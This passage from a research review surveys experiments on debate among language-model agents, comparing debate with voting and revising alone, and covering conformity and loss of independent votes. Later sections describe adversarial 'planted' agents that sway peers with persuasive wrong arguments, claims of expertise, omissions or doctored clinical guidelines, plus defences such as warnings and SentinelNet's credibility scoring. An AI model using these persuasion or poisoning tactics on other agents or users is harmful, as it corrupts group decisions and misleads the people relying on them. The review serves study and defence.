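The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees. This assumption holds when identical agents all read one another's answers. It can fail when each agent sees only its neighbours, because the agents then read different answers and their beliefs diverge.

Debate also fails to raise average accuracy when the agents differ from the start. Suppose one agent has the counts (3, 1), another has (1, 3), and each reads both answers. On average one of the two answers is right, so the stronger agent's chance of being right falls from 3/4 to 4/6, the weaker agent's rises from 1/4 to 2/6, and the average stays at 1/2. Choi and colleagues prove that this group average is a martingale when all the agents see one another's answers and their counts have the same total.

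A more questionable assumption is that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Agents in the model count answers without reading the reasons for them, so they can't notice a mistake in a peer's reasoning. The model makes the gain from beneficial revisions, (1 − p)B, exactly equal to the loss from harmful ones, pH. It also leaves out any effect of asking the question again, which by itself made GPT-4o more accurate in the experiment by Hao and colleagues.

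The theorem therefore describes agents that can't tell good answers from bad ones, and only experiments can show how closely real agents resemble them. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B over five rounds of debate. Accuracy stayed at 80 percent on medical questions and 79 percent on a sentence-completion task, as the theorem predicts. But it fell from 49 to 40 percent on formal logic and from 77 to 73 percent on grade-school word problems.

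These series also begin after the first round of debate, when the agents had already lost accuracy on some tasks. A Qwen agent working alone scored 81 percent on arithmetic and 87 percent on the word problems. After one round of debate, the five agents averaged 54 and 77 percent.

Part of this loss may come from unfinished replies. Choi and colleagues limited each reply to 512 tokens (words or word fragments). When Batra and colleagues tried the same limit on a newer Qwen model, it cut off 28 to 50 percent of replies before the final answer. A cut-off reply counts as wrong, even if the agent would have answered correctly.

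### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven tasks, using five copies of the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1 percent for a single agent, 76.9 for a vote, and 73.8 for the best form of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9. More rounds of debate usually lowered accuracy. When every Qwen agent read all the others' responses, the average fell from 73.8 percent after two rounds to 70.5 after five.

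With Qwen, debate scored lower than voting mostly because of two tasks. On arithmetic, voting scored 99 percent and two rounds of debate scored 76, and on the word problems the scores were 94 and 89. Debate was one to three points ahead on medical, commonsense and preference-labelling questions, a small difference for tests of about 300 questions each. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored almost the same on each of four tasks.

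These results seem to contradict those of Du and colleagues, who found that debate beat voting on word problems. Choi and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to the way a program reads the final answer out of an agent's reply. They scored Qwen's word problems with the earlier program and with their own, which told agents to put the answer in a fixed format:

| | Earlier program | Fixed format |
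|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.2% | 87.1% |
| Vote | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| Two rounds of debate | 75.3% | 88.7% |

Debate scored eight points above the vote with the earlier program but five points below it with the fixed format. Debate had apparently helped the agents write answers the program could read.

Batra and colleagues had a similar problem, because unreadable answers were most common before the debate began. Counting them as wrong made debate look about three points better than a vote. On questions where every agent's answer was readable, the gain was 1.2 points for both Qwen3.5-9B (from 88.0 to 89.2 percent) and Gemma-4-E4B. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.5 points, which could be chance, but its accuracy changed more on particular types of question. It fell from 75.7 to 71.6 percent on knowledge questions and rose from 73.9 to 78.1 percent on questions about safety, such as whether to refuse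 a request.

Groups of different models show larger gains and larger losses. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed every possible group of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group debated 100 questions per task for two rounds, and the researchers repeated this with five random samples. The table shows the accuracy of the vote before and after the debate for seven of the ten groups.

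| Group | Commonsense questions | Academic questions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0% | 82.6 → 81.0% | 93.6 → 94.6% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
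| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8% | 40.0 → 28.0% | 61.0 → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

After debate, all ten groups did worse on the commonsense questions, seven did worse on the academic questions, and four did worse on the word problems. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, but the losses of seven points or more are hard to attribute to chance. Most of the groups that lost heavily included Mistral, by far the weakest model.

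Adding a stronger model to a weak group could make debate useful, but the group remained less accurate than the stronger model alone. On the academic questions, debate raised the accuracy of a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents from 65.0 to 68.0 percent, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent.

Wynn and colleagues also counted individual answer changes and found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. The study had no control in which agents answered again without seeing their peers' answers, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from reading peers and how much from answering again.

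Choi and colleagues tried to improve debate by changing its rules. Under one rule, any agent that gave the correct answer had to keep it. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average over the seven tasks from about 71 to 83 percent, well above the 76.9 percent from a vote without debate. No real system can use this rule, because it requires knowing the answers. Two practical versions made debate more like a vote by using the majority's answer in place of the correct one. In one, an agent kept its answer if the majority shared it. In the other, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30 percent of the time. Both averaged between 75 and 76 percent after five rounds, just below the vote.

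### Debate compared with revising alone

A debating agent reads more text and answers more often than an agent that votes once. To separate the effect of peers from that of the extra reading and answering, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared three rounds of debate with their two controls, in which agents read unrelated reasoning or revised alone. In each case, the final answer was the most common one among the ten copies of a model. The table also gives the accuracy of one agent that answered once.

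| Model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard arithmetic | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard arithmetic | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard arithmetic | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
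| Llama-3.1-8B, academic questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic compared with a single answer, but agents that revised their answers without seeing a peer did slightly better, and so did agents that read about other problems. Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, because each agent had to read nine others.

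Debate also removed correct answers that only a few agents held. After three rounds on the academic questions, at least one of the ten Llama agents had the right answer in 89.3 percent of cases when they revised alone, but in 69.3 percent when they debated. For Qwen, the figures were 87.7 and 74.3 percent. Someone able to check every agent's answer would therefore have found a correct one more often when the agents revised alone.

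The worst case was Ministral on arithmetic, where in 100 attempts the agents reached the right answer when they revised alone but missed it in debate. Before those debates, 96 of the groups had at least one correct agent. In 56, a majority was correct, so a vote at the start would have given the right answer.

The limit on reply length also affected these scores. When Bertalanič and Fortuna first ran the academic questions with a limit of 350 tokens, Ministral scored 40.7 percent in debate and 67.0 percent alone. By the last round, 82 percent of its debate replies hit the limit before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens shrank the gap from 26 points to 3. Unreadable replies can't explain Ministral's collapse on arithmetic, because they made up fewer than 1 percent of replies there.

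Showing each Qwen agent two peers instead of nine made almost no difference to accuracy. In a preliminary arithmetic test with the much larger Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 58.6 percent with debate and 63.0 percent when agents revised alone. On average, 96.5 percent of the debating agents ended on the same answer. The problem therefore persisted in a larger model, at least within the Qwen family.

### More and less agreeable debaters

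If agents give in too easily, a designer might tell them to be more stubborn. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts ranging from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who puts harmony ahead of accuracy. They gave these prompts to debaters running Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and tested every combination in five-round debates.

Prompting debaters to be more or less agreeable had a small effect on accuracy. On commonsense questions, 45 combinations of these prompts for two Qwen debaters scored between 82.0 and 83.9 percent, with the lowest score when both were peacemakers. The best combination beat an ordinary debate by about a quarter of a percentage point. For one Qwen and one Llama debater, 81 combinations scored between 79.0 and 82.1 percent, compared with 81.0 percent without the prompts. Qwen working alone scored 85.5 percent, higher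 than any of these combinations.

The prompts had a larger effect on harder academic questions, where the best and worst combinations of Qwen and Llama differed by 5.9 points. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. The evidence for this is thin, because they chose the best combinations after seeing the scores, and with so many combinations, some would score well by chance. On the commonsense questions, Qwen and Llama did best together when both were troublemakers.

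In some of the debates tested, a separate agent acted as judge and picked one debater's answer. Making the judge more or less agreeable hardly changed the results, but having a judge helped pairs of debaters, who can't settle a disagreement by majority. For two Qwen debaters on the academic questions, adding a judge raised accuracy from 66.6 to 71.1 percent.

Adding a third debater raised accuracy further. Three Qwen agents without a judge scored 72.1 percent, about six points more than one agent. But Yao and colleagues compare their debates only with a single agent, so some or all of that gain may come from taking a vote among three answers, which they did not test separately.

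Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This loosely resembles Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students made no fewer errors when accuracy earned a prize.

### Answers settled before the reasons

Reading peers' reasons should give an agent a chance to find its own mistake. Batra and colleagues tested when that happens by running three copies each of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. They compared three rounds of debate with a control without peers, which they call reflection.

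The forced-choice test, which makes an agent answer before it writes any reasoning, covered all three models. For responses in which an agent changed its answer, the table shows how often the forced choice already matched the new answer.

| Model | Already settled in debate | Already settled in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

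In all three models, about half or more of the changed answers in debate came before the agent had written any reasoning of its own. In these cases the written reasons followed the decision, even though such reasons often look like a check of the peers' work. Adding neutral filler before the forced choice didn't remove the difference for Qwen, so the delay itself wasn't responsible. Adding the model's reasoning about a different question shrank the difference from 43 points to under 5, but mostly because the figure for reflection rose to 48 percent. The result of that control is hard to interpret.

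An agent that decides early may still have considered its peers' arguments, since a network can process an argument while reading it. The peers' reasoning did influence the agents. In Qwen, a peer's answer alone multiplied the odds of that answer over the agent's own by about 1.8. The reasoning without its final-answer line multiplied them by 3.7, and the full message by 7. The reasoning usually points to an answer even without that line, so these figures can't fully separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the stated answer.

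How the prompt described a peer also mattered. Describing a peer as having a strong record on similar questions, rather than a poor one, multiplied the odds that a model adopted its answer by 1.8 in Qwen, 2.4 in Llama and 6.7 in Gemma. Calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public had a smaller effect in every model, and almost none in Llama. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models barely used their peers' past answers until they had written profiles of those peers. Perhaps models can use a peer's reliability when it is stated outright, but have trouble inferring it from a list of answers.

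### How many independent votes remain

Debate barely changed accuracy in the experiment by Batra and colleagues, but it made all three agents more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. The three Qwen agents did so on 6.6 percent of questions after three rounds of reflection and 9.8 percent after three rounds of debate, an increase of 3.1 points (calculated before rounding). The rate for Llama rose by 7.4 points, from 11.8 percent with reflection to 19.2 percent with debate, and the rate for Gemma was 3.6 points higher with debate.

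Debate mostly strengthened the side that was already ahead. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen groups and Llama groups each ended up unanimous on its answer 76 percent of the time. When the agents reflected alone, this happened 54 percent of the time for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama.

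Batra and colleagues summarise the loss of independence as an effective number of votes. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of agents in the same group. If each score has variance v, the average of n scores has variance

( v / n ) × ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ ).

The average of m independent scores has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much:

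m = n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ ), which is 3 / ( 1 + 2ρ ) for three agents.

Three agents count as three votes if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), as 1.5 votes if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and as one vote if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1).

Even in the idealised model, debate lowers the effective number of independent votes. In the example with beliefs of (2, 1), the three agents first answer independently and count as three votes. After one round, each agent's chance of being right depends on the same three answers. This produces a correlation of 1/12 and reduces the three votes to the equivalent of 18/7, or about 2.6. Real agents lost their independence much faster than the agents in this model.

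| Questions and rounds | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| All questions with a reference answer, 3 rounds | 1.07 | 1.27 to 1.62 |
| Questions on which the agents first disagreed, 3 rounds | 1.15 to 1.33 | 1.80 to 2.34 |
| The same kind of question, 12 rounds | 1.02 to 1.07 | 1.70 to 2.10 |

The ranges cover the three models. Even groups whose agents never communicated were worth fewer than two independent votes over all questions, because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for copies of the same model. The rows for initial disagreement leave out questions on which all three agents gave the same first answer, so they show the effect of communication more clearly. After twelve rounds of debate, 94 to 99 percent of these groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent of groups whose agents reflected alone. The twelve-round test used only 600 questions, and far fewer began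 with a disagreement, so the exact values are less certain than the large gap between the conditions.

A group with an effective number near one can still be accurate. Three agents that always agree count as one vote even if they are right 90 percent of the time, because the second and third agents add no confirmation. A user who sees a unanimous answer after a debate should trust it about as much as one agent's answer, and a designer who uses disagreement as a warning sign will get fewer warnings.

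### When debate helps

Debate can improve on a vote only when the vote is wrong. On Choi's arithmetic questions, five Qwen agents scored 99 percent by voting, so further discussion could raise accuracy by at most one point but could lower it by much more. In the chest problem, the opening vote is wrong, so debate could correct it.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) studied debate on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either, so a proposed solution can be checked against their statements. The agents' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the group mattered most, while speaking order and whether agents could see one another's confidence made little difference. Majority pressure discouraged individual agents from making corrections, but the better groups could overturn a wrong consensus by following valid arguments.

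*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports a larger benefit from debates between two different models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on formally defined questions about cause and effect. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. One model presents its reasoning, the other looks for flaws in it, and they debate until they agree. Debate raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from about 78 to 87 percent and Qwen3's from about 84 to 89 percent, so even the stronger model improved by debating a weaker one.

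These debates differ from the unsuccessful ones in several ways at once. The agents were capable enough to test an argument, the questions had answers that an argument could establish, and the participants were not all copies of one model. In *CRAwDAD*, one agent was also assigned to find flaws. These results fit Hussain and Nielbo's finding that step-by-step reasoning protects agents mainly in subjects where they can derive the answer.

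None of these conditions seems to be enough alone. Anyone can derive the answers to arithmetic problems, yet debate sharply lowered Ministral's accuracy on them, presumably because the model couldn't reliably tell a correct calculation from a wrong one. Diversity doesn't guarantee a gain either. Mixing Llama with Mistral usually lowered accuracy in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, although the group with one of each model improved by 5.6 points on academic questions and 3.4 on word problems.

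Choi and colleagues tried a weaker kind of diversity, giving copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On medical questions, these agents scored 84.2 percent with two rounds of debate and 82.4 percent with a vote. On word problems, a similar group that included a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3 percent with debate and 93.7 percent with a vote. A role in the prompt changes how an agent writes, but the copies still share many of the underlying model's mistakes.

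*CRAwDAD* also leaves the size of debate's benefit uncertain, because it measures gains against each model's accuracy when working alone. A model can improve by reconsidering its own answer without a partner, as Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents did. Giving Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 the same number of attempts without showing them each other's arguments would show how much of the nine-point and five-point gains came from the debate.

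## How one persuasive agent moves a group

The agents in these debates were all trying to answer correctly. But a group may contain an agent that argues for a wrong answer, perhaps because someone has tampered with it or because its owner has other aims. Such an agent can harm the group by casting a wrong vote and by sending messages that change how the others vote.

A planted agent that always votes for the wrong answer makes a group less accurate even if no other agent reads what it writes. Suppose honest agents answer a two-option question independently and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority of three such agents is right 90 percent of the time. If a planted agent replaces one of them, both remaining agents have to be right, which happens 64 percent of the time, a loss of about 26 points. The loss is 12 points in a group of five and 4 in a group of nine.

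Extra honest agents therefore dilute a wrong vote. They may not dilute a wrong argument, because every one of them can read it.

### One planted debater

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which three copies of a model debated over three rounds of answers. One copy had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA, medical entrance exams and a set on US Supreme Court cases, with 100 questions per task and five runs of each test.

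They tracked two quantities. A is the share of questions on which the majority vote is right, and G is the share of the other agents' answers that match the planted agent's. The attack succeeds if A falls and G rises between the first round and the last:

change in accuracy = A(last) − A(first)

change in agreement = G(last) − G(first)

The planted agent's wrong vote already counts in the first round, so the change in accuracy mostly reflects what happened during the discussion. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, then the change in agreement, in percentage points.

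| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |

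In the four weaker models, the planted agent won over many of its peers, and the vote became less accurate on every task. There was no control in which agents answered again without debating, so some of the lost accuracy may come from answering again. But random changes would be spread over several wrong options, so they can't easily explain why agreement with the planted agent rose by as much as 43 points.

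GPT-4o agents moved away from the planted agent on all four tasks. The accuracy of their vote still fell by about six points on two of them, and adopting the planted answer can't explain this. The agents may have moved to other wrong answers, or the difference may be noise. Because the persuader and its listeners were copies of the same model, the table also can't show whether GPT-4o resists false arguments well or writes unconvincing ones.

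Amayuelas and colleagues also report a larger figure, a drop in accuracy of 10 to almost 40 percent. This figure appears to compare the final vote with that of an all-honest debate, so it includes the effect of the persuasive agent's own wrong vote as well as that of its argument.

More persuasive arguments generally reduced accuracy further. When the planted agent used arguments that the experimenters had selected for persuasiveness, GPT-4o's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 5 points instead of rising by 2.6, and GPT-3.5's fell by 32 instead of 26. Agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, even in debates of up to nine rounds. Larger groups, with up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by a similar proportion from round to round. One would expect this if adding agents reduces the planted agent's share of the vote but doesn't make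 its arguments less persuasive.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, report that one planted agent lowered accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, nearly the same range as in the earlier work, and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 percent. They too found that more agents, more rounds and simple warnings did not reliably help. Giving the planted agent retrieved documents could make its flawed arguments seem more credible, even when the documents were a poor match. The basic design and most of the conclusions follow the earlier work, so the study is closer to a repetition than to evidence about a different kind of group.

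Extra rounds don't help, perhaps partly because the damage happens early. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent saw only part of the evidence, so the group had to pool what its members knew. In some groups the agent with the key evidence reported it honestly, and in others that agent lied. The honest groups found the truth more often, and about 85 percent of the final gap appeared as soon as the agents first read one another's testimony. Part of that gap exists because the lying agent also withheld the key evidence.

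### A representative that consults its peers

Many systems put one agent in charge of the final answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied a representative agent that reads five peers' answers and short reasons, then decides for the user. Up to five of the peers had instructions to argue for the same wrong option, and the rest tried to answer correctly. Models generated the peers' answers, but each peer wrote only once and none saw the representative's reply, so the design is closer to scripted peers than to live debate.

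The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MetaTool and BBQ. MetaTool's questions are about whether a request needs an external tool and, if so, which one. BBQ tests for social bias with short stories about people. Some of the stories don't contain the information needed to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown".

Ko and colleagues varied the number of planted peers for six models. On science and engineering questions, one planted peer lowered each model's score by less than three points compared with five honest peers. Three planted peers lowered scores by 10 to 22 points, and five lowered them by 19 to 44. Gemma3 12B scored 0.5 percent with five planted peers, so it followed them almost every time.

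This is partly due to the prompt, which required the representative to choose based on its peers' responses and not to explain its choice. An agent that simply reported the majority answer would be following the instructions. Each planted peer also replaced an honest one, which raised the count on one side and lowered it on the other.

The other experiments varied the planted peers' ability and the length and style of their arguments, mostly with two sizes of Qwen2.5 as the representative. The table compares three effects, in percentage points of accuracy. The figures for BBQ and MMLU-Pro are averages over all the questions used.

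| Change | Representative | BBQ | MMLU-Pro | Is a tool needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one planted peer to three | Qwen2.5-7B | −13.9 | −8.9 | −11.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | −23.0 | −15.4 | −47.2 |
| Three planted peers, from the 7B model to the 14B | Qwen2.5-7B | −5.3 | −7.4 | −18.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | −9.5 | −6.1 | −30.3 |
| One planted peer, from one sentence to three paragraphs | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.4 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
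| | Qwen2.5-14B | −5.0 | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The number of planted agents mattered most. In the most extreme result, the 14B representative faced three planted copies of itself and scored 8.8 percent on the yes-or-no question of whether a tool is needed, where guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

The representative didn't know which model had written which response, so a peer's ability could influence it only through the text. On MMLU-Pro, replacing a single planted 7B peer with a 14B one lowered the 7B representative's score by only 1.2 points, compared with 7.4 points when there were three planted peers. Better arguments seem to have swayed the representative mainly when the wrong answer already had a majority.

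GPT-4o was probably the most capable model in the comparison, but it wasn't the most persuasive. The Qwen 14B representative scored 35.1 percent on MMLU-Pro against three GPT-4o peers, 32.0 percent against three Gemma3 12B peers, and 31.3 percent against three copies of itself. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments are more persuasive when they come from the same family of models. But Gemma3 is from a different family and still lowered the score more than GPT-4o did, so a shared family isn't necessary. GPT-4o may simply be worse at arguing for false claims.

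Argument length had a noticeable effect mostly on BBQ. For the 14B model, the long arguments ran to about 250 words and the short ones to about 50, while the honest peers wrote one sentence each. The longer argument lowered the 14B representative's accuracy by about 10 points when the story contained the answer, but made no difference when the right answer was "unknown". Ko and colleagues write that a long argument can be as disruptive as a larger planted group. That roughly holds for the 7B representative on BBQ, but for the 14B one, a second planted peer lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points on the questions where length lowered it by about 10. A longer text also contains more claims, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

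In a test of style, three planted peers stressed their own expertise, set out structured evidence or appealed to emotion. None of these styles made them more persuasive to the 7B representative, and its accuracy rose slightly on some BBQ questions. But claims of expertise and structured evidence lowered the 14B representative's accuracy in every group of MMLU-Pro subjects. On BBQ, all three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points when the right answer was "unknown", but not when the story contained the answer.

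Reasoning partly protected the representative from peer pressure, and here too it helped mostly when the model had something to check. The researchers also tried o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as the representative, with GPT-4o as the planted peers. Against five peers, o4-mini scored 72 percent on stories about race that contained the answer, compared with 52 percent for GPT-4o in the same role. On stories that didn't contain the answer, o4-mini scored 28 percent and GPT-4o scored 24 percent.

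### Neutral agents on contested issues

Researchers can also compare the influence of a team's size with that of its members' ability on questions with no right answer. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 2,600 debates about basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and equal pay. One team argued for a proposal and the other against it. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running GPT-4o sided with the debater it found most persuasive.

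In some debates, one team used a more capable model than the other, such as GPT-4o-mini against GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives the share of turns in which the neutral agent sided with the team described. Each figure averages the debates in which that team argued for the proposal and those in which it argued against it. This cancels out the neutral agent's own leanings, such as its strong opposition to the death penalty.

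| Team | Share of turns won |
|---|---|
| Twice as many debaters, equally capable | 62% and 65% in two sets of debates |
| Equal numbers, more capable | 67% |
| Twice as many debaters, more capable | 79% |
| Half as many debaters, more capable | 62% |

Choi, Kim and colleagues conclude that neutral agents conform to the majority and, even more strongly, to the more capable side. The evidence for the majority effect is weaker than it looks. If the neutral agent picked at random among three equally good debaters, the team of two would win 67 percent of the time, slightly more often than it did in the experiment, so the neutral agent could have ignored team size. Larger majorities won more often when the debaters used GPT-3.5-turbo, but random picking would also produce that pattern.

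The effect of ability is more convincing. A single capable debater facing two weaker ones won 62 percent of the turns, compared with the third expected by chance. The result still depends on the models chosen, and a smaller gap in ability or a larger majority could reverse which of the two effects is stronger.

The capable minority prevailed in this experiment, but a single capable peer barely moved the representative in the experiment by Ko and colleagues. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Here the task was to name the most persuasive debater, which directs attention to argument quality, while the representative had to draw a conclusion from everyone's responses. Facts can also anchor an answer in a way that opinions on basic income cannot.

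### Confident falsehoods and stubborn peers

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested persuasion without a majority on either side. A judge read a neutral, factual argument for the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question and a forceful, emotional argument for a popular falsehood, then picked one. Both arguments had the same word limit. Five small open-weight models, of up to 14 billion parameters, each played the judge and both debaters.

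The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. To give more weight to confident mistakes, Agarwal and Khanna define a confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, or CW-POR. If c is the judge's confidence on a question,

CW-POR = (sum of c over the questions the judge gets wrong) / (sum of c over all questions).

The value of c is the confidence the judge states, on a scale from 1 to 5, divided by 5 and multiplied by the probability the model assigns to its choice. A stated confidence of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. Suppose a judge gets one of four questions wrong. If c is 0.8 for the mistake and 0.4 for each right answer, CW-POR is 0.8/2.0, or 40 percent. If c is 0.2 for the mistake and 0.6 for each right answer, CW-POR is 10 percent.

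Most of the models did best when arguments were capped at 90 to 120 words. With longer arguments, Mistral-7B's rate rose again, while the rate for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, stayed low. But Phi-4 was still fairly confident when it was wrong, so users couldn't rely on its stated confidence to spot its errors.

These results can't show how much the forceful style contributed, because no version of the test presented the falsehood in a neutral tone. A model may also favour some of TruthfulQA's misconceptions without any persuasion.

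An agent can mislead a group without being dishonest. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated which disease a photographed plant had, and the researchers counted how often each model cited another's reasoning when it changed its verdict. Qwen-VL cited GPT-4.1 882 times and Grok-4.20 324 times. GPT-4.1 cited Qwen-VL 145 times, and Grok cited Qwen-VL 10 times. Grok changed its verdict in only 1.3 percent of cases and was among the least accurate of the three.

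An agent that never yields has more chances to persuade than to be persuaded, whether or not it is right. The counts rely on the agents' explanations of why they changed, which may be unreliable. But Grok's verdicts show that it did not change its position, and no one had told it to mislead anyone.

### Why misleading arguments look like good ones

A listener should give an argument weight only if such an argument is more likely to exist when the claim is true. In terms of odds,

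odds after = odds before × P( argument | claim true ) / P( argument | claim false ).

Suppose an honest peer can find a convincing argument for a right answer 80 percent of the time and for a wrong one 20 percent of the time. A convincing argument from this peer is four times as likely when the answer is right, so a listener who started at even odds should end up 80 percent sure. A planted agent that can argue equally well for any answer is just as likely to be convincing when the answer is wrong, so its argument shouldn't change the listener's confidence. The two agents could write the same message, so the listener can't tell from the text alone which response is right.

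One of Ko's examples shows how reasonable a misleading argument can look. In a story set at a crisis centre for domestic violence, a man has just started getting counselling, and a woman "is an experienced therapist who was able to help". The question is who provides counselling to survivors. Four peers answered in one sentence each, while the planted peer took five to argue that the story doesn't quite state that the woman counsels anyone. The representative accepted this and answered that there was not enough information. The same caution would have been correct on the BBQ questions whose answer is "unknown".

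Models also seem to judge arguments partly by surface features. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of what is persuasive with records of which arguments had changed people's minds. The models gave more weight to credibility signals and topic overlap, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. The extra weight on credibility fits the 14B representative's response to claims of expertise. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can debate persuasively and sway people's beliefs, yet fail to show that they understand how good an argument is or whether it has supporting premises.

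Omissions are especially hard to notice. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes 10,500 trials in which models chose between an authentic clinical guideline and a doctored copy. They picked the doctored copy 40.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They did worst when the copy had its drug warnings removed, choosing it in 61.7 percent of those trials. Removing a warning adds no false statement that a reader could question. Three models with reasoning enabled chose correctly 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for the other eighteen.

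A listener that can check the claim doesn't have to judge the speaker. Without such a check, the listener faces the limit Hu described for filters, since it can't recognise a misleading argument any more reliably than a wrong answer.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to warn the honest agents that one participant might try to mislead them. When Amayuelas and colleagues did this on TruthfulQA, accuracy generally rose and agreement with the planted agent fell, but not for every model. They did not measure whether warned agents also rejected correct advice, which is the usual side effect of prompts that increase resistance. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader worked with an adviser that gave misleading advice. How often the leader rejected the wrong solution depended strongly on its prompt, which included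 a warning about the adviser, but also on the task, the order of the agents and even their names.

Another option is to use stronger reasoners. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models held on to their initial beliefs better than other models, and that sharing a model's intermediate thinking made the model much more persuasive. Showing agents one another's full reasoning therefore makes both honest experts and planted agents more influential.

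Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, try to detect the planted agents and cut them off. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to give every message a credibility score, using more than 100,000 pairs of messages from simulated attacks. If R(good) is the score of an accurate response and R(bad) the score of a misleading one in the same context, the main part of training minimises

− log σ( R(good) − R(bad) ),

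where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the accurate response scores well above the misleading one. A second part of the training compares accurate responses with a reference answer.

In each round of a debate, every protected agent scores its peers' messages and ignores the few lowest-scoring agents from then on. Each agent decides separately, so there is no central monitor that could fail or be attacked.

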